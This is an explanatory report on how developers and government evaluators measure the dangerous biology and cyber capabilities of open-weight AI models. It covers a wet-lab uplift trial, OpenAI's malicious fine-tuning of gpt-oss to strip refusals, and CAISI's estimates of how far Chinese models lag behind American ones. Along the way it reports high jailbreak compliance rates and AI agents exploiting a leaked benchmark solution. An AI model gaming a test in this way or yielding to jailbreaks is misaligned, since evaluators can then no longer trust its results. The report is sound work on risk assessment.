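After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. The upper limit of the interval makes a tenfold effect from the models of mid-2025 very unlikely,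 at least for beginners.

Kaufman had worried in 2023 that everyone would soon have a "personal amoral virologist advisor". The AI models of 2025 were not that good, or the beginners could not use them well. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In one task the models often gave wrong answers, which a beginner may not notice. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and those with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping.

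Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered questions and wrote code for biology problems, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The report's figure of a 4.16-times improvement is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. Access gave no benefit on one set of long-form virology questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. These two results illustrate this well, although their tasks and participants differed. The warning also applies to the hackathon, which was a written task.

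Hong and colleagues point out that the trial does not give a worst case. Their participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and someone with a biology degree might get much more from the same model. But the laboratory also provided equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

Newer models are also much more capable than Llama 2, which kept inventing its citations. Marshall and colleagues summarise the closed developers' assessments as of July 2026. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical capability. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level. These judgements are precautionary and don't measure how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory.

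The trial used no open-weight models, but its results are relevant to them because open-weight models tend to catch up with earlier closed ones. By CAISI's estimate, GLM-5.2 is roughly level with the closed models of December 2025, which are several months newer than those in the trial. If the same is true in biology, which CAISI's estimate does not establish, anyone can now download a model at least as helpful as the ones Hong and colleagues tested. A similar trial of today's best closed models, again with the classifiers off, might be the most direct way to forecast how much next year's open-weight models will help a beginner.

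### What the newest open-weight tests compare

Developers have since adopted the idea of marginal risk and use it mostly to justify releases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight coding model from Meta. In tests of biological and chemical knowledge and of experimental design, the model did no better than other open models such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder. The report concludes that releasing the model is unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe.

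Reflection AI reasons in a similar way about Beam, a much larger model. It rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". The models it compares Beam with include Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

Both conclusions reasonably answer the question of what one more release adds, but they rely on the moving baseline that Özcan and colleagues object to. To avoid what it calls a "boiling frog" scenario, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of risk in advance. A group of people working without any AI would provide a steadier comparison. Gopal and colleagues had no such group in 2023, so they could not show that Llama 2 was dangerous. For the same reason, evaluators in 2026 cannot establish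 a new model's safety just by finding that it scores the same as other open models.

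## gpt-oss, 2025: estimating what others could make of a released model

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. They were the company's first open-weight models since 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so many more people can run and modify it than a model the size of GLM-5.3.

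In other recent releases, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, the developers had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the version the developer released, which an attacker has no reason to keep. Wallace and colleagues work at OpenAI, and before the company published gpt-oss-120b, they built and tested the kind of derivative they were worried about, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. The Llama 2 hackathon had also used a derivative, but only after Meta had published the weights.

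### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is at least 5,000 times the cost of the Llama 2 derivative, which was about $200.

The team first made a version that almost never refused and was otherwise about as capable as the original. They also trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own best methods. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

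The researchers wanted to know whether a modified gpt-oss could reach "High" capability, a level defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities. In biology, a High model gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would be more capable than the open-weight models people could already download. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

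### What the extra training added

In biology, the special training raised scores a lot on some tests. On a test of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the specially trained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. Some of that gain came from removing the refusals and some from greater ability. The specially trained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that weakness.

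The biology version scored slightly below o3 overall. It was one point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests and behind on the rest. SecureBio ran four more tests and found it about level with o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. It was usually stronger than the open-weight models, but mostly by small margins, and was clearly ahead of all three only on a new set of questions about real laboratory errors.

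OpenAI did not give the rival models the same extra training or tools, so this comparison was uneven. The most dangerous modified versions of those models might do better than these scores suggest. The comparison therefore overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which is the safer error, by making the model look like a bigger step than it was.

In cybersecurity the extra training barely helped. The specialised version did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored three points below o3. No model completed any of OpenAI's five cyber ranges unaided, although OpenAI rates four of them as easy. The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference, and browsing the web helped it only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from poor time management,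 trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with hacking.

An attacker can also just try again. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of puzzles that the model solves within *k* attempts as

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is less than 1 if repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. To take invented numbers, suppose *p* is 10%. If the attempts are independent (α = 1), twelve of them solve 72% of the puzzles. If α is 0.5, they solve only 31%. When the team fitted this curve to gpt-oss, it reached 75% on the professional puzzles after about 367 attempts. They thought that so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network, but perhaps not a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines.

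OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The researchers thought the release might add slightly to publicly available biological capability but would not significantly advance it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

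### How firm the ceiling is

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and the evaluation group METR. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published review, and it could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days (METR, 2025). METR counts five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented.

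The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can see the modified model's scores but not which scores would have stopped the release.

METR also notes that OpenAI's threat model would not cover a biology start-up that retrained gpt-oss extensively and published the result for others to use. This is a large exclusion, because companies do build on one another's weights, as Nvidia did when it extended GLM-5.2.

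Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the model's maximum capability might be higher than they measured. Their tools were basic, and their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Training on a large body of new documents might also add knowledge that their shorter training could not.

One of their results is relevant to that last possibility. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology material in the training data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount. The team suggests that attackers may therefore gain little by adding the material back. They may be right, but a model trained on half the material may already have learned most of what is in the other half, so the comparison is weak evidence about topics that a developer has removed completely.

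According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. He thought the release made people safer on balance, but saw a roughly 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High. That is a substantial chance of error for a decision OpenAI cannot reverse.

### After the release

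Once the weights were public, anyone with enough money and skill could try to build a version of gpt-oss that exceeded OpenAI's estimate. Many people have downloaded the model, and versions of open-weight models that don't refuse requests are common, but this is not evidence that any derivative of gpt-oss has or hasn't exceeded the estimate. To find out, someone would have to find or build the strongest derivative they could and run the same tests on it. An outsider cannot easily repeat the study because OpenAI kept its specialised versions private and at least one of its biology tests is unpublished.

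The answer also matters less as stronger open-weight models appear. A criminal who can download GLM-5.2 has less reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss, though gpt-oss may still be useful because it runs on one chip.

In a blog post, thezvi warns of a different risk, that rivals can train their own models on text that gpt-oss produces, a method called distillation. This passes on some of the model's abilities without reusing its weights, and OpenAI's study did not measure it. The post describes distillation as the main practical downside of the release and predicts that the gap between Chinese and American models would narrow. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. Its index measures the size of the gap, but not whether gpt-oss helped to close it.

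### No worse than what is already out

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models rests on the argument that a release gives attackers something new only if the new model is more useful to them than the best public model. A model's usefulness here includes that of everything people could make from it.

The argument works if the models are equally easy to obtain and run. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and thezvi points out that gpt-oss is much faster, cheaper and easier to run. Someone with a single chip might get no use from Kimi K2 and a good deal from gpt-oss, even if the two models score the same.

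Under this argument, tests of released models are also evidence for the next release decision. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss was generally stronger. Moonshot AI and Alibaba then released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking during the study. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with its modified model in biology, which strengthened the case for publishing gpt-oss.

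Meta went on to use gpt-oss in the same way for its Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion parameters. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add much risk beyond "the current ecosystem baseline", as *CWM* (2025) puts it. To represent that baseline, Meta chose gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and its own Llama 4 Maverick. These are some of the results in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*:

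| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking puzzles solved, out of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Meta's private exploitation tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 40.7% | 25.7% | 27.3% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 15.9% |

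CWM did not have the best score on any of these tests, so Meta's conclusion follows from its results. But the results also show how one release raises the baseline for judging the next. In virology, gpt-oss raised the highest score in Meta's comparison group from 27.3% to 40.7%. Without gpt-oss, CWM would have come first at finding errors in protocols, though within the margin of error. A developer could now release a model much better at virology than CWM and still argue that it was no more dangerous than what people already had. However, the true baseline was probably high before gpt-oss, because Meta's group did not include DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2.

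The relative test compares models only with each other, so it can also hide how capable they all are. Even CWM, the weakest of the four, matched the human experts' score of 22% on the virology questions, though written questions are a poor guide to laboratory work.

### Small steps on a rising baseline

Özcan and colleagues object that comparing each new model only with those already released lets danger build up. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI agree, and warn that a series of releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of risk without any clear jump. They want developers to consider absolute risk as well. thezvi describes the same problem: OpenAI could release a better model because it improved too little on the models people already had, and the next developer can do the same.

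A fixed limit would stop the climb, and OpenAI's rule had one, the High threshold, though nobody outside the company can check where it lies. Meta's framework also describes outcomes to avoid, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, but the report bases its "moderate" rating mostly on the comparison with other models.

The baseline has risen. In OpenAI's 2025 study, no model could finish an easy cyber range unaided. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates.

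Small permitted steps probably explain only part of this rise. As thezvi complains, Meta and DeepSeek had released earlier models without visibly asking what a malicious user could turn them into. A developer that applies no rule can raise the baseline by a lot at once, and more careful developers then measure their own models against the higher baseline. The least careful developer therefore sets *b*, which is a bigger weakness of "no worse than what is already out" than the size of each permitted step.

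The best reply is in the same blog post. If other companies will release their models anyway, a developer that matches them changes little, and a rule of "no better at all" would work only as a norm that everyone followed. This is hard to dispute for a single release. But each release also becomes a baseline for judging later ones, as gpt-oss did for CWM, and anyone who judges releases one at a time will miss that effect.

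A fixed limit may already matter. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. If open-weight models follow closed ones in biology about as quickly as they do in general ability, some would have reached that level by mid-2026. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, so this estimate is a reason to test open-weight models for that level but doesn't show that any have reached it.

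### The test that Meta left out

Meta did not try to retrain CWM for harm. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

This assumption is wrong for open-weight models because the user doesn't have to be the expert. One skilled person can make and publish a derivative that thousands of people without that skill can download. Meta accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging in its report that a fuller cyber evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning, which it intends to add.

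The omission may not have changed Meta's conclusion. Refusals hardly affected the biology scores. The highest refusal rate Meta reports is 3–4%, for gpt-oss on two private tests. In the hacking tasks, gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the attack, which may have lowered its score. If so, Meta underestimated the baseline, and CWM was further below it than the table shows.

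The effect of new training is harder to guess. If it improved all four models equally, their order would stay the same. But Wallace and colleagues think that cyber training did little for gpt-oss because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent. A model with less of that training might have more room to improve, and leaving out the test would then make it look safer than it is. The small gain OpenAI measured therefore can't replace the test that Meta did not run on CWM. Meta also gave the models only two basic tools and 15 minutes for each attempt at a hacking task, so an attacker with more time or tools might get better results from any of them.

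Meta's report is still more thorough than what most developers publish. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, which the research organisation RAND published in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers largely designed today's evaluation practices for closed models, and that these practices overlook risks specific to open weights. They set four standards, PE1 to PE4, for what they call proportional evaluation, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

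The review measures how well developers test their models, not how dangerous the models are, so a weak model could fail every standard and harm nobody. But anyone who compares a new model against public ones is mostly relying on models whose developers did not meet these standards. The next developer, or an institute such as CAISI or UK AISI, has to do the missing tests after release.

### What carries over to a derivative

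A test of a released model gives a minimum for what people can make from it, and a stronger version that testers build themselves raises that minimum:

best possible derivative ≥ best version the testers built ≥ released model.

This applies to the best derivative and not to each one, since careless training can also make a model worse.

Strictly speaking, OpenAI's "worst case" is also a minimum. It estimates the maximum only if no attacker does better than OpenAI's engineers did in 2025. That was a reasonable assumption at the time, because few attackers had comparable staff, data or methods. It becomes less reasonable as training methods improve, and Z.ai later reported large gains from training an unchanged base model further.

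The finding that people can remove refusals also applies to later models, but the released model's refusal score does not. Its score of zero on OpenAI's long biology questions did not predict what a derivative would do. Other measures of behaviour also change easily. Meta raised CWM's score on an honesty test from 44.8% to 56.8% just by changing its prompt instructions, and retraining could change the score much more, in either direction.

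New tools can raise the most that others can get from a model, without any training. When Meta gave models a search tool for questions about scientific papers, the models scored dramatically higher. Someone could write a tool next year that does the same for a model published in 2025. Cheaper computing has a similar effect. If the price of running gpt-oss falls to a tenth, an attacker can make the 367 attempts in OpenAI's estimate for what 37 used to cost. An estimate of the maximum therefore holds only for a particular date and budget, and testers have to repeat the work when either changes.

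## The US government's DeepSeek evaluations, 2025–2026: measuring the distance to the frontier

Since September 2025, as new models have come out, CAISI has repeatedly measured how far the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. The Chinese companies it has studied publish their weights and the leading American ones mostly don't, so this gap also roughly measures how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

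In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, R1 caused alarm that China was catching up and briefly pulled down US stock markets. President Trump's AI Action Plan later directed CAISI to evaluate China's leading models and publish the results.

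### Four models, and what each one suggested about the next

CAISI published its first evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1, from August) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls this the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek by a government agency. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick summarized the results as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The difference was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more of the tasks.

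CAISI also found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. This result matters to a company choosing a model to deploy unmodified, but much less for models derived from R1-0528.

In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had just released, and published the model's scores beside those of the older models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four of the eight tests.

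| Model | Released | Cybench | CVE-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 54.8 | 79.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 56.2 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 63.0 | 86.9 |

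Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions. In CVE-Bench the model has to exploit publicly known flaws in real software, and in SWE-Bench Verified it has to fix reported bugs in open-source programs. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

Straight-line forecasts from the Cybench scores would have been too high for both V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The score more than doubled in the four months to May 2025, and a line through those two points reaches about 48% by August, when V3.1 came out and scored 40.0%. A line through the May and August scores reaches about 44% in November, but Kimi K2 Thinking also scored 40.0%. A reader relying on these scores would then probably have expected the hacking skills of Chinese models to stay about the same.

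On CVE-Bench, the same reader would instead have predicted too low a score. Scores hardly changed between May and August, so extending the trend in a straight line gives about 37% for Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 50.5%. CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That description is fair for Cybench but hard to reconcile with a 14-point rise on CVE-Bench.

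Some of these differences are probably noise. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so R1-0528 and V3.1 are less than two puzzles apart. The answers to public tests can also leak. NIST reports that AI agents found a Cybench solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file, and that the edit history of the programs in SWE-Bench Verified can reveal the fixes.

The forecast of a plateau was never properly tested, because by the next evaluation CAISI had switched from Cybench to CTF-Archive-Diamond, a harder set of 285 hacking challenges. Evaluators replace most benchmarks once models get good at them, so scores on a single test rarely show a long-term trend.

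### One scale for changing tests

CAISI (2026) dealt with this problem in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026. It used item response theory, introduced earlier, to put 35 models on a single chart based on their results on 16 benchmarks.

CAISI starts with a grid that has a row for each model and a column for each task. Many cells are empty because few models have been tested on every task.

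Evaluators can put results from an old test and a new one on the same scale by using models that have taken both. If those models solve 60% of the old tasks and 30% of the new ones, the new tasks must be harder, and evaluators can account for that difference when placing a model that has taken only the new test.

A model's chance of success depends on its ability θ minus the task's difficulty δ: p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For one model and one task,

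p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ).

If models A and B attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

(odds for A) / (odds for B) = e^(θ_A − θ_B).

The method assumes that the better of two models has the same advantage in odds of success on every task, easy or hard. CAISI multiplies each model's ability by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), so that a 400-point lead corresponds to ten times the odds of success, as in chess ratings. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 800 means nothing on its own.

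V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The difference is 460 points, so V4 Pro's odds are lower by a factor of 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time:

- GPT-5.5's odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
- V4 Pro's odds are 4 / 14.1 ≈ 0.28.
- V4 Pro's chance of success is 0.28 / 1.28 ≈ 22%.

The same 460-point gap implies different success rates on other tasks. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99% of the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 88% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves it 20% of the time, V4 Pro should solve it less than 2% of the time. An easy test can therefore make a large gap between two models look small.

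### Turning points into months

CAISI estimates the lag in months by finding an older American model with about the same score. For V4 Pro this was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, eight months before V4 Pro came out.

CAISI also draws a trend line for each country. As CAISI explains in its later assessment of GLM-5.2, it counts a model as a frontier model if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country, and it fits a straight line through those models by least squares. In the V4 Pro evaluation the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. If the American line rises by *b* points a month, a model that is *g* points below it is

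lag = g / b

months behind. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 came out in the same week, 460 points apart, so a lag of eight months implies an average rise of about 58 points a month.

American progress was much less even than that. Scores rose from roughly 800 points for GPT-5 to 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in six months, or about 33 points a month. They then rose by about 100 points a month over the 11 weeks to GPT-5.5. A 200-point gap would equal a lag of six months at the slower rate and two at the faster one.

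The gap in points between American and Chinese models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If American progress speeds up and Chinese companies follow exactly the same path eight months later, straight lines through the two sets of models' scores will move apart, although the lag is still eight months. This matters for the claim that China is falling further behind, which is how The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented CAISI's chart. The lag in months is more useful than the gap in points for estimating when an ability will reach open-weight models.

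Chinese models were also improving quickly. Digital Today notes that V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had released in late January. That is around 70 points a month, though a rate based on two models could easily be due to chance.

In July 2026, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier, two months less than its estimate for V4 Pro. China's apparent progress in catching up may be partly due to changes in the tests. CAISI had added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly. On the tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of V4 Pro, except on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it solved 39% to V4 Pro's 32%.

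### Two months, four months or eight

CAISI also looked at DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best closed models. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the distance "feels further" than that.

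Epoch AI gets shorter lags from its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index also uses item response theory, but it estimates difficulty by benchmark, whereas CAISI does so by task. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2023 at about three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3). For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months.

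Part of the disagreement with CAISI comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It resamples the benchmark results to allow for noise, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grows from four months to six.

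The two organisations also compare different groups. CAISI compares countries, so it counts OpenAI's gpt-oss as American, while Epoch AI counts it as open-weight. V4 Pro was available for only the last five weeks of the period Epoch AI averaged over.

| Estimate | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | about 8 months | V4 Pro on CAISI's nine tests |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's figures | about 2 months | V4 Pro on tests that DeepSeek chose |
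| *DeepSeek-V4* | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek's own judgement |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | about 3 months | average since January 2023 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | average for January to May 2026 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | about 6 months | GLM-5.2 on a changed set of tests |

Epoch AI thinks its own figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

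By late October 2026, the distance looked small on another general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth, three points behind the best American model.

### Where the extra months come from

The gap between two months and eight comes mostly from the choice of tests. These are CAISI's results for V4 Pro and three closed models, in percent, with the three mathematics contests averaged:

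| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Three mathematics contests | 98 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
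| **Ability score** | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead on the science and mathematics tests. It is far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert (2026), who write the newsletter Interconnects, focus their criticism on these three tests. They argue that the tests have a "huge impact" on the overall score and may exaggerate the real difference. They object that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest, that nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

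CAISI's weighting supports their point. CAISI weights its five domains equally and splits each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. If one counts only the nine tests in the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each carry a fifth of the total weight, because each is the only test in its domain. PortBench carries a tenth, so the three together make up half of the total, while each mathematics contest carries a fifteenth.

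The estimated hacking score is a particular weakness. CAISI filled in the missing results with the same statistical model it used to calculate the ability scores, which assumes that one number describes how good an AI system is at everything. If V4 Pro is better or worse at hacking than at other tasks, the estimate may partly hide the difference.

The assumption that a model has a single ability fits V4 Pro only loosely. A difference of 460 points should mean a 14-fold difference in odds, but the odds implied by the average scores differ only about fivefold on CTF-Archive-Diamond and about 1.5-fold on SWE-Bench Verified. Some shrinkage is normal, because every test contains tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can. But the difference between the two tests suggests that V4 Pro is closer to the frontier in some skills than in others.

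### Do private tests catch models that have memorised the public ones?

A developer can train on a public test, either deliberately or because the questions are widely available online, and the model's score then overstates what it can do. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune harder for public benchmarks. Private tests avoid much of this problem, and CAISI describes both PortBench and its ARC-AGI-2 set as uncontaminated.

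The software results seem to fit this explanation, but they don't show that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, had almost the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one. Either OpenAI's model has the same problem, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from middling ones. V4 Pro's results are close to those of GPT-5.4 mini on nearly every test that both took, and the main exception is mathematics.

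Including harder and less familiar tests is still reasonable. All four models average above 90% on the mathematics contests, so the best one cannot lead by much. A developer's own list of benchmarks also deserves the least trust, because the developer knows which results look good.

### CAISI's answer, and the question of tools

CAISI's evaluation, published two weeks before the criticism, already partly answered it. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on results. This rules out one kind of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks were representative, or that one abstract puzzle test should count as much as three mathematics contests. One of CAISI's charts is also selective, since it contrasts DeepSeek's benchmarks with only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro was behind.

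Brand and Lambert's other objection applies equally to Epoch AI and CAISI, which both test models with simple, standard tools. For programming tasks, the model gets a command line and a loop that lets it keep working until it has used a fixed number of tokens. Programmers use models inside more elaborate software, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and developers train their models to work in it. Brand and Lambert point to Bun, a programming tool that was moved from one language to another in a change of a million lines of code, although benchmark results suggest that models can't yet do this kind of work. Brand and Lambert want testers to give each model the tools and prompts that suit it best.

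CAISI gave every model the same tools and token budget so that the results would be comparable. This is a sensible way to compare models but a weaker guide to misuse, because attackers can choose their own tools. It is unclear whether better tools would shorten the lag, since they might help V4 Pro more or less than GPT-5.5. Brand and Lambert report no test of this.

The two critics also disagree about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, thinks the best open-weight models are close to the closed ones in real use. Lambert also finds the benchmarks imperfect but thinks the gap is larger. Using Epoch AI's index, they put the lag since R1 at roughly three to seven months.

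CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way, which is about half a month at 58 points a month. This margin covers noise in the results but not the choice of tests, which can change the estimated gap by six months. For planning, a range of four to eight months is a better estimate of the gap in spring 2026 than any single number.

### Slow trends and sudden jumps

A series of evaluations like CAISI's is good for detecting slow changes. If the lag fell from eight months to six and then to four on the same tests, that would be strong evidence that open-weight models were catching up, and a steady rise would be evidence that they were falling further behind. CAISI would need to keep enough of its tests the same to show that the change came from the models rather than the tests.

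Repeated tests can also show changes in relative cost. In September 2025, GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI compared. Across the seven, V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Sudden jumps are harder to forecast. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level in the summer of 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. The gap reopened in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models. A forecaster could not have predicted from the earlier scores that a new way of training was about to arrive.

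In another jump in the CAISI results, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6, released 11 weeks earlier. A forecast based on the average lag would put open-weight models at GPT-5.5's overall level in late 2026. But the average doesn't show whether they will match its hacking ability at the same time, earlier or later.

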